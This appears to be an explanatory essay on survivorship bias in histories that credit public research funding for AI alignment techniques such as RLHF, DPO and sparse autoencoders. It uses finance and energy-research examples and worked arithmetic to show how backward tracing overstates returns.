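# Survivorship bias in tracing alignment techniques back to public science

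## What is a research lineage, and where does survivorship bias enter?

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted or succeeded, because the rest are no longer visible. Histories of artificial intelligence (AI) can easily make this error. A writer who wants to know whether government research funding pays off may pick a method that works today, trace it back to a grant made forty years ago, and conclude that such grants are worth the money. This search misses the grants that came to nothing, since no working method leads back to them.

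An alignment technique is a method for making AI systems act as the people who build or use them intend. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a score for them and adjusts itself to score higher. With human feedback, the scores derive from people's judgements of the program's answers. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that pays for research, describes the aim in *Reinforcement Learning* as responses "aligned with human preferences".

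Public science means research that governments or public agencies pay for, wherever the researchers work. It includes research done in a university laboratory on an Air Force grant or by a company on a government contract, but not research that a company laboratory funds from the company's own revenue.

A lineage is an account that links a present technique to the earlier research that the account's author names as its source. Each piece of that earlier research is an ancestor. The following example is condensed from NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*. NSF grants supported Barto's research at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he and Sutton worked out the foundations of reinforcement learning. Developers now use reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach ChatGPT and other chatbots to answer helpfully and accurately.

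Those two sentences make no claim about research funding in general, but NSF then concludes that the two men's legacy "underscores the importance of sustained federal investment in basic research". Barto, in Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, calls the history of the field "a convincing demonstration" of the principle that basic research drives technological progress. Both draw a conclusion about all basic research from one line of research that succeeded.

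The usual way to build a lineage is backward tracing, which starts with a success and looks for the research behind it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Overview of Evaluation Methods for R&D Programs*, a handbook for managers of public research, includes this among its standard methods. It says the method can be used to suggest that research is worth its cost, by comparing the value of a proven innovation with the cost of the programme that underpinned it. That comparison omits the cost of programmes that underpinned nothing. The handbook warns that cause and effect are hard to establish and that tracing is slow, expensive and requires a good deal of judgement, but it does not list the selection of successes as a limitation.

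The handbook also describes tracing forward from a programme to whatever came of it. That helps only if the evaluator did not pick the programme for its results. Someone who traces Barto's grants forward to ChatGPT has still chosen the grants for their outcome. A forward study removes the bias when the investigator chooses the research without regard to outcome and then records what became of all of it.

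### The funds that disappeared

Finance has the best-measured case of the bias. A mutual fund pools savers' money and invests it, and funds that do badly often close or merge into better ones. McDonald (2004) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Mutual-Fund Math Puts A Sheen on Returns* that research firms such as Lipper and Morningstar traditionally discarded the records of dead funds from their databases, because customers used them to look up funds that were still running. But newspapers and fund companies also used these databases to describe how mutual funds in general had done.

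For the ten years to 2003, the University of Chicago's Center for Research in Security Prices calculated that surviving US stock funds gained an average of 8.8% a year, but that the average fell to 7.2% when it included funds that no longer existed. The bias could also reverse a conclusion. In the five years to June 2004, 60% of the surviving actively managed funds that invested in large companies had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Fewer than half had done so when closed and merged funds were included.

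Elton, Gruber and Blake note in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1996) that funds tend to disappear because they performed poorly, so deleting them from the data raises the average return. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues studied 2,071 American funds from 1962 to 1995. They found that the 725 funds no longer operating at the end had trailed the 1,346 survivors by about 4% a year.

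They also found that the bias grew with the length of the sample period, from 0.07% a year in one-year samples to about 1% in samples longer than fifteen years. Their explanation is that fund companies seem to close a fund after several poor years rather than one. In their model, the bias would not change with sample length if companies considered only the latest year. Research may show a similar pattern, since lineages commonly span decades and sponsors may also wait several disappointing years before giving up. This is only an analogy, though, and the mutual-fund figures cannot be applied to research.

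Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because the funds had been too small to appear in any published source. Even their corrected figures therefore understate the bias somewhat. A line of research that ended early and left few papers would probably be hard to find for much the same reason.

Elton, Gruber and Blake addressed survivorship bias by listing every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and following all of them, including those that later merged. People who study this problem call such a list a denominator, meaning the whole set from which the successes came. For research, the denominator is either all the lines of research or all the spending, and the choice matters. Some people in the fund business objected to McDonald that the dead funds were mostly small, so the survivors better represented the average investor's experience. The objection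 is fair because counting funds ignores how much money each one held, although McDonald also found a fund that had raised $2.1 billion at its launch in 1999 and had merged into a smaller one by 2003.

Many readers will know survivorship bias from the story that the statistician Abraham Wald told the US military during the Second World War to armour its bombers where the returning planes had the fewest holes, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, went through the surviving record and found no advice about armour in Wald's memoranda, though a colleague of Wald's later confirmed the reasoning. The memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), include an example in which 400 planes set out and 380 return, 60 of them with hits. Assuming that enemy fire brought down the missing 20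 and that every hit is equally dangerous, Wald estimates that a plane has about an 85% chance of surviving any one hit. He can draw conclusions about the missing planes because he knows how many took off, but a historian who starts from working alignment techniques doesn't know how many lines of research were begun.

### Two questions that lineages run together

With a denominator in view, it is possible to separate two questions that a lineage tends to blur:

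1. Of the alignment techniques that worked, how many had ancestors in public science?
2. Of the lines of research that public money supported, how many led to a technique that worked?

A line of research here means work on one approach by several projects over a period of years. The hit rate is the share of lines that led to a technique in use.

Tracing techniques backward can identify their ancestors but not the hit rate, meaning the share of publicly funded research that led to a working technique, no matter how many techniques the historian traces or how carefully. Suppose every alignment technique in use had a public ancestor. Governments could have chosen their research well, or they could equally have funded nearly all the early research in the field, good and bad, so that whatever later worked was bound to have some public money behind it. In the second case, adding more and more publicly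 funded failures to the history would push the hit rate towards zero and leave the lineages unchanged. Similarly, we can't work out a child's chance of becoming a concert violinist from the fact that nearly every concert violinist had lessons as a child.

The two answers can also differ in the opposite direction. A small public agency might back three lines of research in a field that private laboratories dominate, and all three might succeed. The agency's hit rate would then be perfect, even though few techniques in the field would have public ancestors.

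A sound lineage establishes that the hit rate is above zero, which is useful if somebody has claimed that such research never leads anywhere. It can also show how an idea reached its users. Backward tracing can even find that the sponsor played only a small part. The U.S. Department of Energy handbook describes a study that SRI International, a research institute, carried out for NSF in the late 1990s. SRI traced six innovations back and rated NSF's part in each as high for the internet and computer-aided circuit design, moderate for a method of moulding plastics, moderate to low for magnetic resonance imaging and fibre optics, and low for the mobile phone. Because the study started from six things that had worked, it can't show how many of the engineering projects NSF supported over the same decades led to nothing in particular.

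Selection often begins before historians start work. Shortly after Barto and Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, Hager (2025), then head of NSF's computing directorate, wrote to researchers about ideas that "started in the lab and took decades to mature". With the directorate's fortieth anniversary approaching, he asked them to help "identify and develop these stories". NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* is a collection of this kind, running from the image database ImageNet through neural networks and reinforcement learning to the language app Duolingo. Every strand ends in something people use. Organisations collect their achievements for anniversaries, and there is nothing underhand about that, but a reader who treats the collection as a sample of what NSF paid for is in the same position as the newspaper with the Lipper database.

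### Hindsight bias and mistaken credit

Two other errors appear in the same histories. Critics of lineages sometimes group all three together, but the errors are worth separating because they have different remedies.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. *The Entrepreneurial State Cannot Deliver Without an Entrepreneurial Society*, a critique of state-led innovation policy, compares innovation to cutting a path through dense jungle, where people can see the way they came but can't tell which way ahead leads to ruin. Reinforcement learning now looks like an obvious choice for past funding, but Barto recalled in an interview for Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025) that many people had dismissed it and that he sometimes could not get funding.

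Hindsight bias distorts how a writer sees a case in the sample, while survivorship bias affects which cases get into the sample, so a writer can avoid one and still commit the other. Barto's history, for example, is almost free of hindsight bias. He stresses that the first project lay well outside the mainstream and that other researchers at first rarely cited the work. He compares research policy to reinforcement learning, in which a learner must sometimes exploit what already works and sometimes explore by trying things whose results it cannot fully anticipate. But his article follows an attempt that found a great deal, while by this description most of the evidence on whether exploration is worthwhile lies in the attempts that found nothing.

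Mistaken credit is the error of treating an ancestor as necessary when the technique would have arrived without it. Much of the argument over this error concerns Mariana Mazzucato's 2013 book *The Entrepreneurial State*, which, in the IMF's summary (2020), argues that much private innovation relies on government-funded research that private firms can't or won't pay for. José Luis Ricón replied in Nintil's *Thoughts on Mariana Mazzucato's Entrepreneurial State* (2021) that contributing to an outcome is different from being necessary to it. He doubts that Apple would have died without the money it once received from a bank with some government guarantees, but he thinks a NASA programme really was crucial to SpaceX. He expects that the internet would have come without the military network ARPANET, only later, and in cases like that the proper credit is for the years saved.

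Evaluators use the term "additionality" for how much of a benefit would not have happened without the programme. Michael Littman, a division director at NSF, was making a claim about additionality when he said that many AI breakthroughs "wouldn't be possible" without Barto's research. He may well be right, but a sequence of grants and papers can't show it, because the same sequence would exist even if another group had been two years behind with the same results.

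Correcting one of these errors does not correct the other. An ancestor can be indispensable and still be the only success among a hundred lines of research. Equally, every line in a programme can lead to a working technique that private laboratories would have produced anyway. Ricón also complains about survivorship, saying that people who favour industrial policy mostly discuss the policies that succeeded and seldom ask why others failed.

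### Budgets and patience

This matters because people cite lineages as reasons to fund research. A funder choosing what to support next year doesn't know how any of the proposals will turn out, so it needs some idea of how often similar proposals have succeeded. A low hit rate wouldn't rule out funding, since one success may be valuable enough to pay for many failures, but judging whether it is also requires knowing what the failures cost.

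People also use lineages to argue for patience with work that has no application yet. Barto, in Communications of the ACM, points to the long "incubation" period before citations to his work took off, which may encourage a researcher whose own subject has gone twenty years without a use. A slow start may be quite common among techniques that eventually succeeded, but the sponsor of a slow line needs to know how many of the lines that still had no use after twenty years ever acquired one. Success stories don't provide that figure because they leave out the lines that still have no use.

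## What do the published lineages of alignment techniques claim?

Several people have written histories of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and probably no other alignment technique has a better-documented past. The histories start at different points, including a 1977 Air Force project in Massachusetts, a Tetris experiment in Texas and a French treatise on logic from 1662. Each of these relates to only one part of the technique.

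### How RLHF works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the method that later work on chatbots adapted. They wanted to train programs on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it, such as getting a robot to scramble an egg. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to score all of it would cost too much. So they trained a second program to predict people's judgements and used its predictions as the scores.

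Three processes run at the same time:

1. The learning program acts in its environment, for instance a video game, and produces a record of what it did.
2. People watch pairs of clips from that record, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better clip. They can also call a tie or say that they can't compare the two.
3. A neural network, now usually called the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and the learning program uses ordinary reinforcement learning to earn higher numbers.

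People supply choices and the reward model supplies numbers, so the method needs a rule that connects them. Let R(A) and R(B) be the totals of the predicted rewards over clips A and B. The rule is:

P(a person prefers A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is about 73%, and if A leads by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because people make mistakes even when one clip is far better.

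With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true scoring formula on a set of simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and with human feedback the program never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered. When the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, so rallies went on indefinitely.

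*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the version for language models. People compare answers to the same request, a reward model learns to score whole answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

### The rule for turning choices into scores

Each ancestor may have been necessary for RLHF, useful but not necessary to the people who built it, or merely similar to it. An ancestor was necessary if, without that research, RLHF would have come years later or not at all. This is a stricter test than whether RLHF has a component of the same kind. Any version of RLHF that learns from comparisons needs some rule for turning choices into scores, but that doesn't mean it needed the particular people who published the rule.

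Christiano and colleagues took the rule from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and relate it to work on choice by the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard. But the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same model in 1929 to rank chess players. If people working on chess and on statistics could each arrive at the rule, RLHF researchers would very likely have had it without Bradley and Terry. Neither Christiano and colleagues nor Lambert and colleagues name anyone who funded this research.

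Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons were a good choice by training the reward model on true numerical scores instead. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither approach was consistently better in the Atari games. An experiment like this can show how much a component contributes to a method, but not how long the field would have gone without that component if one research group had never existed.

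### The nearest relatives

Judging by the 2017 paper itself, its closest ancestors are little-known studies of preference-based learning. Christiano and colleagues cite ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They say that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues in France, and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli.

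The differences are mostly in scale. Akrour's group asked for comparisons of entire runs rather than short clips, and worked on small problems where researchers chose by hand which features the program could use. Wilson and colleagues at Oregon State University tested their method on simulated human feedback. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human effort, and they present scaling up as their main contribution.

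So this research was useful to them by their own account, but it is less clear whether they needed it. Several groups in different countries published so many papers on the subject in six years that losing any one would probably have made little difference, though losing all of them might have mattered a great deal.

A European Union research programme and a French government grant helped to pay for Akrour's 2012 paper, so this link includes public science that a history of American federal funding would miss. The 2017 paper acknowledges support from OpenAI and DeepMind and names no grant. DeepMind belonged to Google, and OpenAI was then a non-profit funded by donations, so a company and philanthropists paid for the work of combining the parts. Much of the later work on language models also came from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

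### TAMER, which left out reinforcement learning

Lambert's lecture slides start the history of RLHF before language models, with TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). In TAMER, as *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes it, a person watches a program play and presses one key to show approval and another to show disapproval. The program builds a model of the person's reactions and chooses the action it predicts the person will like best.

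Nine people trained programs to play Tetris this way. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other methods in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared five or fewer. Some of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. An NSF fellowship and a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work.

Christiano and colleagues call TAMER's approach "less similar" to their own than the preference-based papers, although both TAMER and RLHF learn a model of human approval. This is because a reinforcement learning program tries to maximise all its future reward, while TAMER only tries to do what the trainer likes now. Knox and Stone thought this was enough because a human trainer has already considered the long-term effects before giving feedback. They wrote that a reinforcement learning algorithm might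 be able to use the model of the trainer's reactions, but that this would be "unnecessary extra computation".

An early landmark in the history of reinforcement learning from human feedback deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning. "Similar" is probably the fairest description of its link to the method of Christiano and colleagues. They knew the work and may have learned something from it, but they trace their method to other people.

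### Barto, Sutton and the Air Force

The reinforcement learning part of RLHF traces back to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton. In his history for Communications of the ACM, Barto says that their first funding came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, beginning in 1977, for a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The project examined a theory by Harry Klopf, a scientist at an Air Force laboratory. Klopf thought that living things, and even single neurons, seek to maximise something like pleasure, whereas most researchers thought that living things seek equilibrium.

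In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview in Communications of the ACM, Sutton adds that Klopf himself got the Air Force to fund the programme. Klopf was disappointed that machine learning had become pattern recognition and had lost the idea of an agent that learns. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton soon followed as a graduate student. Barto remembers five years with no teaching, during which the professors in charge left them alone.

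The Air Force asked for annual reports and a final report, and NSF, which funded the research later, also asked for reports. Neither sponsor expected a device, patent or product. After examining Klopf's theory, the group dropped parts of it but kept the idea of a learner that tries to maximise its total reward over time without anyone telling it the right answer. Sutton's 1984 dissertation developed temporal-difference learning, which helps a program work out which of its earlier actions contributed to a much later reward. The group's papers drew few citations until more people understood and used reinforcement learning.

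RLHF descends indirectly from the work at Amherst. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari programs with an "actor-critic" algorithm, in which one part of the program acts and another predicts how well things will go. Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used an early version of this in a 1983 paper on balancing a pole on a moving cart. But the 2017 paper cites nothing by Barto, and cites Sutton only as a co-author of a 2011 paper on training a controller for a prosthetic arm. This isn't strong evidence against influence, because researchers usually cite the tools they used, not the work from which those tools developed.

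There are better reasons to doubt that RLHF needed this particular research. Barto calls his article a rediscovery and lists people who had the idea first. Alan Turing proposed a machine that would learn from pleasure and pain in 1948, and Arthur Samuel's draughts program improved by playing against itself. Samuel worked at IBM, so tracing the line back one step further leads to a private company. Since several people had already had the idea, it would probably have come back without the Amherst group, although nobody can say how much later.

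The chatbot version of RLHF also makes less use of the distinctive features of Sutton's method. Lambert and colleagues point out that the language model writes a whole answer, receives one score and is finished. The long-delayed rewards that temporal-difference learning was good at handling therefore hardly arise. Algorithms in the Amherst tradition still work well on this simpler problem, and many developers chose them, so Sutton's method is a useful ancestor, but the evidence doesn't show that it was indispensable.

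### Taking reinforcement learning out

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later technique, comes close to an experiment on this question. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University published it in 2023. It trains a language model on the same kind of comparisons but without the reinforcement learning step.

DPO starts from the goal that RLHF usually sets for a language model, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from the original model. A number β (beta) controls how heavily drifting counts against it. Mathematically, the ideal model for this goal gives each answer a probability proportional to:

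(its probability under the original model) × e^(reward/β)

Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the probabilities:

reward = β × log(new probability / original probability) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels out in a comparison of two answers. The rule for turning choices into scores can therefore use the language model's probabilities directly. A developer adjusts the model until those probabilities fit people's choices, without a separate reward model or trial and error.

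DPO shows that developers can train a chatbot on human preferences without a reinforcement learning algorithm, much as Knox and Stone had argued for their simpler setting. It still uses Bradley and Terry's rule. But Rafailov and colleagues found DPO by solving a problem that arose in RLHF, and they might never have looked for it otherwise. DPO therefore doesn't show that the field could have done without reinforcement learning in the first place.

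Developers have since used both. Meta reported in 2024 that it had used DPO to train its Llama 3 models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, largely on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and had used reward models of human preferences for more general requests. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, first with DPO and then with reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic publish less about their methods, but both were still using reinforcement learning in 2026.

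When a computer checks the answers, the program learns by trial and error from rewards, as Barto and Sutton envisaged, but that step uses no human feedback. Their line of research can therefore become more important to AI companies while its connection to RLHF weakens.

### How NSF words its claim

NSF has published two accounts of this history. On its page about reinforcement learning, NSF says that the research it funded "helped lay the foundation" for today's systems, which rightly leaves room for other sponsors. In its article on the Turing Award, NSF says that its projects "made possible" Barto's contributions. That is hard to reconcile with Barto's own history, in which the Air Force paid for the start of the work. Neither account mentions the Air Force.

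The Turing Award article also lists the NSF programmes that supported Barto. The first one listed is the National Robotics Initiative, which the US government launched in 2011, a year before Barto retired, so it can't have made possible an algorithm from the 1980s. The other page names a different programme, in energy, power, control and learning, as an early supporter. This fits better with Barto's recollection that his NSF money came from the division responsible for electrical engineering.

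The page on reinforcement learning also gives more credit to others. It attributes dynamic programming, a way of breaking a long series of decisions into smaller steps, to researchers at the RAND Corporation. The page describes RAND only as a think tank, but RAND depended heavily on Air Force contracts in the 1950s, so this work was public science too.

Both accounts list chatbots trained with human feedback among the results. According to the Turing Award article, methods "built on Sutton and Barto's work" underpin these chatbots. That is reasonable for the learning algorithm, but the comparisons and the reward model have other origins, and a reader could easily conclude that all of RLHF grew out of Barto's grants. Sutton makes a more modest claim in his interview with Communications of the ACM, saying that reinforcement learning can be seen as "a collection of tools" and that RLHF uses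 those tools. He doesn't think language models fulfil his programme, because in his view they learn from people and not from experience.

### What one case can demonstrate

Of all these claims, the largest is Barto's "convincing demonstration" that basic research drives technological progress.

His example does show that research on an odd theory, done with no product in mind, can lead to widely used technology. According to Barto, the researchers could spend years on the subject without pressure to publish, which gave them time to compare Klopf's ideas with the work of psychologists and engineers.

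But one case can't show how often such research succeeds. Barto could have written the same article whether one in ten or one in a thousand of the exploratory projects these agencies funded in the late 1970s led to something useful.

By the time reinforcement learning reached chatbots, it had passed through company laboratories and depended on large neural networks and a lot of computing power. Barto says that successful research funding needs a mix of basic and applied work. His example is consistent with that, but we can't tell from it how much each contributed to the result.

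### Disagreement over where RLHF began

Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF back much further than anyone else, to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French work of 1662 that advised readers to weigh how probable an outcome is as well as how good it would be. They call RLHF "the intellectual culmination of several distinct domains" and include Jeremy Bentham's attempt to calculate pleasures, twentieth-century theories of rational choice, experiments on animal learning and the mathematics of automatic control. They credit Klopf with bringing trial-and-error learning back into the field. In *The Basics of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, part of the RLHF Book, Lambert later condensed the story to a convergence of three areas: the study of preferences, control and reinforcement learning, and deep learning.

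This long ancestry suits their purpose, which is to find assumptions that RLHF inherited without much examination, such as that a single number can represent what people want, or that it makes sense to combine many people's preferences into one model. An idea can shape a technique in this way even if no engineer has read the original book. But it would be a mistake to read the same list as a set of necessary causes.

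Lambert and colleagues also note that the literature on RLHF seldom mentions inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method, which tries to infer what someone wants from how they behave, is closely related to learning a reward model. They attribute this to the engineering path that led to a stable version of RLHF. Christiano and colleagues do discuss the method, but as an alternative for tasks that a person can demonstrate. A historian who looked only for resemblance would have counted it as a leading ancestor of RLHF.

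With so many candidates, nearly any sponsor of research on decisions, learning or psychology can trace a line from work it funded to ChatGPT. The Air Force, NSF, DARPA and the European Union can each claim RLHF as a success, with some truth. But adding up successes agency by agency counts the same technique several times.

### Sparse autoencoders and the visual cortex

A second lineage, that of sparse autoencoders, traces back to a field that had nothing to do with AI safety. A single artificial neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will stand for something recognisable, such as a place or a programming error. Sparse autoencoders are an alignment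 technique only in a loose sense, since people use them mainly to understand models, though they have also used them to change how models behave.

Published lineages usually trace sparse autoencoders to a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University. Their algorithm reconstructed small patches of nature photographs from as few learned elements as possible. These elements looked like short edges at various angles and resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The US National Institute of Mental Health supported both men. In 2023, a team at Anthropic and, separately, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Cunningham's group cited Olshausen and Field's research as a source of the method.

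The resemblance here is exact enough to write down. Both methods look for a dictionary that makes the following quantity small:

(error in the reconstruction) + λ × (total activity of the dictionary items)

The number λ (lambda) sets how strongly the method favours using few items. To choose the items, Olshausen and Field's algorithm solved a separate problem for every image patch. A sparse autoencoder chooses them in one quick pass, which is a great advantage with the enormous amount of data a language model produces.

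The ancestor was useful but probably not needed. Signal processing engineers in the 1990s were also developing ways to describe a signal with a few elements from a large dictionary, and the later researchers could have started from that work.

This lineage also makes it harder to decide which body of research the success should be measured against. Olshausen and Field were trying to explain vision, and a mental health agency funded their work. If sparse autoencoders count as a return on public science, the right comparison is with everything that agency funded in the hope of understanding the brain, rather than with AI research.

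## How much can tracing backwards overstate the payoff?

The overstatement can be very large, and we can calculate it once we know what the failures cost. In an invented example, public agencies fund 200 lines of alignment research at $10 million each. Four of the lines lead to techniques that come into use, each worth $1 billion. Private laboratories produce a fifth technique. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every technique comes from exactly one line.

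A historian who traces the five techniques back will find public ancestry for four of them, or 80%. But only 4 of the 200 public lines succeeded, a hit rate of 2%.

### From ancestry to hit rate

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects the two percentages. Let S mean that a line succeeded and F that public money funded it. P(F given S) is then the share of successful lines that had public funding, which backward tracing can measure. P(S given F) is the share of publicly funded lines that succeeded, which is the hit rate. We can work out the proportion of lines that were both public and successful by starting from either group, so:

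P(S given F) × P(F) = P(F given S) × P(S)

Dividing both sides by P(F) gives the hit rate:

P(S given F) = P(F given S) × P(S) / P(F)

Here P(S) is the success rate of all lines, public and private, and P(F) is the share of them that had public funding. If private laboratories ran 50 lines, there were 250 lines in total and five successes, so P(S) is 2% and P(F) is 80%. The hit rate is 0.80 × 0.02 / 0.80, or 2%, as expected.

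Tracing lineages gives only P(F given S), the share of successes that were publicly funded. With the same four successes, the agencies' hit rate would have been 50% if they had funded 8 lines and 0.5% if they had funded 800. In both cases, the historian would find that 80% of the successes had public ancestry.

Comparing public research with the average takes a little less information. Dividing the hit rate by P(S) gives P(F given S) / P(F), so the historian needs to know only what share of all lines had public funding. In the example this is 80% / 80%, or 1, so the public lines succeeded at the average rate. If private laboratories had run 800 lines instead of 50, the public share would have been 20%, and public lines would have succeeded four times as often as average.

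### Adding the cost of the failures

The return is the total value that a set of lines produced divided by their total cost. The four successful lines cost $40 million and produced $4 billion, a return of 100. All 200 public lines cost $2 billion and produced the same $4 billion, a return of 2. The overstatement is the first return divided by the second:

overstatement = (winners' value / winners' cost) ÷ (value of all lines / cost of all lines)

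In the example, tracing backwards overstates the payoff by a factor of 50. When the failures yield nothing, the winners' value equals the value of all lines, so the two cancel and the overstatement is total cost divided by winners' cost, or $2 billion / $40 million. If every line also costs the same, the overstatement is one divided by the hit rate.

The table keeps the four public successes and varies the number of public lines.

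| Public lines | Techniques with public ancestry | Hit rate | Return on winners' costs | Return on all costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 40 | 80% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 80% | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| 800 | 80% | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 |

Someone who reads a technique's lineage sees only the second and fourth columns, which are the same in every row. Yet in the last row, the public got back half of what it spent.

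Failed research is seldom worthless, though. It trains people and can save others from trying the same thing. Suppose each of the 196 failures in the original example was worth $5 million in this way. The return on all lines rises from 2 to about 2.5, and the overstatement falls from 50 to about 40. If each failure was worth $10 million, enough to repay its cost, the overstatement is still about 34. It disappears only if the failures return as much per dollar as the winners.

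The hit rate is also a poor guide to the overstatement when failures are cheap. If a sponsor had stopped each failing line after spending $2 million on it, it would have spent $432 million in all. If those failures were worthless, the return would be about 9 and the overstatement about 11, but the hit rate would still be 2%.

### Three winners in energy research

The gap can be much wider in a real programme. *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a US National Research Council report, assessed the energy-efficiency research that the Department of Energy had funded since 1978. Three projects accounted for nearly all the economic benefits that it could measure. It estimated savings of $7 billion from better refrigerator compressors, $15 billion from electronic ballasts (the part of a fluorescent lamp that controls the current) and $8 billion from window glass that lets less heat escape.

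The department had spent only about $12 million on the three projects together, so their $30 billion in benefits was about 2,500 times their cost. The whole programme cost $7.28 billion, and the same benefits were only about 4 times that amount. Counting only the winners' costs therefore overstates the return by a factor of roughly 600. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that nearly three-quarters of the study's financial benefits came from three programmes costing $11 million. A reader who divided the benefits by that sum would have greatly overestimated what such research usually earns.

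The true overstatement is probably less than 600-fold, because the committee's 17 case studies covered only about a fifth of the spending. Dividing their benefits by the full budget includes the cost of the other four-fifths but none of its benefits. In the case studies alone, about $1.6 billion of spending produced about $30 billion in benefits. That is a return of about 19 to 1, which makes the overstatement about 130-fold.

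The rest of the programme may not have done equally well. The committee considered its cases representative and included failures, such as a Stirling engine for cars that cost $231 million, nearly twenty times as much as the three winners together. But it did not choose the cases at random, and it picked the electronic ballasts partly to illustrate high economic benefit. A return of 4 is therefore a cautious estimate for the programme, while 19 may well be too high.

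Both figures also include benefits that industry and other sponsors helped to produce, so they are poor measures of what the department achieved alone. This hardly affects the overstatement, because the same benefits appear in both returns.

### When a few successes pay for everything

Supporters of public research have a good reply to all this. In the invented example 98% of the lines failed and the public still doubled its money. If failures are worth nothing and all lines cost the same, then:

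return = hit rate × value of a success / cost of a line

A success there is worth 100 times the cost of a line, so the agencies break even at a hit rate of 1%. A cautious programme that succeeded half the time would still lose money if its lines cost $10 million each and its successes were worth $15 million.

Payoffs from innovation do seem to be about this unequal. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10% of each set captured 48% to 93% of the returns. Scherer and Harhoff conclude that many economic failures are not enough reason to judge a technology programme badly. The National Research Council likewise found that a few "home runs" produced most of the benefits in energy research, and thought nobody could have predicted which projects they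 would be. It considers a research programme with no failed projects too conservative.

So failures do not by themselves refute the case for funding. Critics who collect them make the historian's mistake in reverse, because a list of worthless projects has a return of zero whatever the rest of the programme achieved. NBER's *The Social Value of Science and Innovation Investments and Sources of Breakthroughs* points out this mistake and gives the examples of Senator William Proxmire's Golden Fleece Awards, which mocked research he considered frivolous, and the attacks on the US government for guaranteeing $535 million in loans to Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that failed.

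But that reply only works if we count the full cost. In a 2016 essay, the funder Open Philanthropy said it would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough. It considered a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 deaths and one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 equally good. This reasoning is sound when we know the odds, but the essay then turned to historical cases where we don't. It cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill, and argued that a portfolio with one such success and many similar failures would probably still perform very well.

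That depends on how many lines there are per success. In the invented example, one success covers the cost of 100 lines, so a funder with 150 lines per success would lose money. A footnote to the essay says that there may be some survivorship bias and that the number of failed projects behind each success is an open question. It argues that the examples do not come from a huge space of possibilities, because few prominent philanthropists were interested in each issue. This is a fair attempt to limit the denominator, but it counts philanthropists, each of whom may have funded a great many projects.

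Coefficient Giving, the same funder under its new name, repeats the argument about portfolios in *Hits-Based Giving*. It also describes some grants that have disappointed it, including work on using gene drives against malaria that has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. But examples of successes and failures don't show how often grants succeed. An online post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find out and offered $1,500 to get it done.

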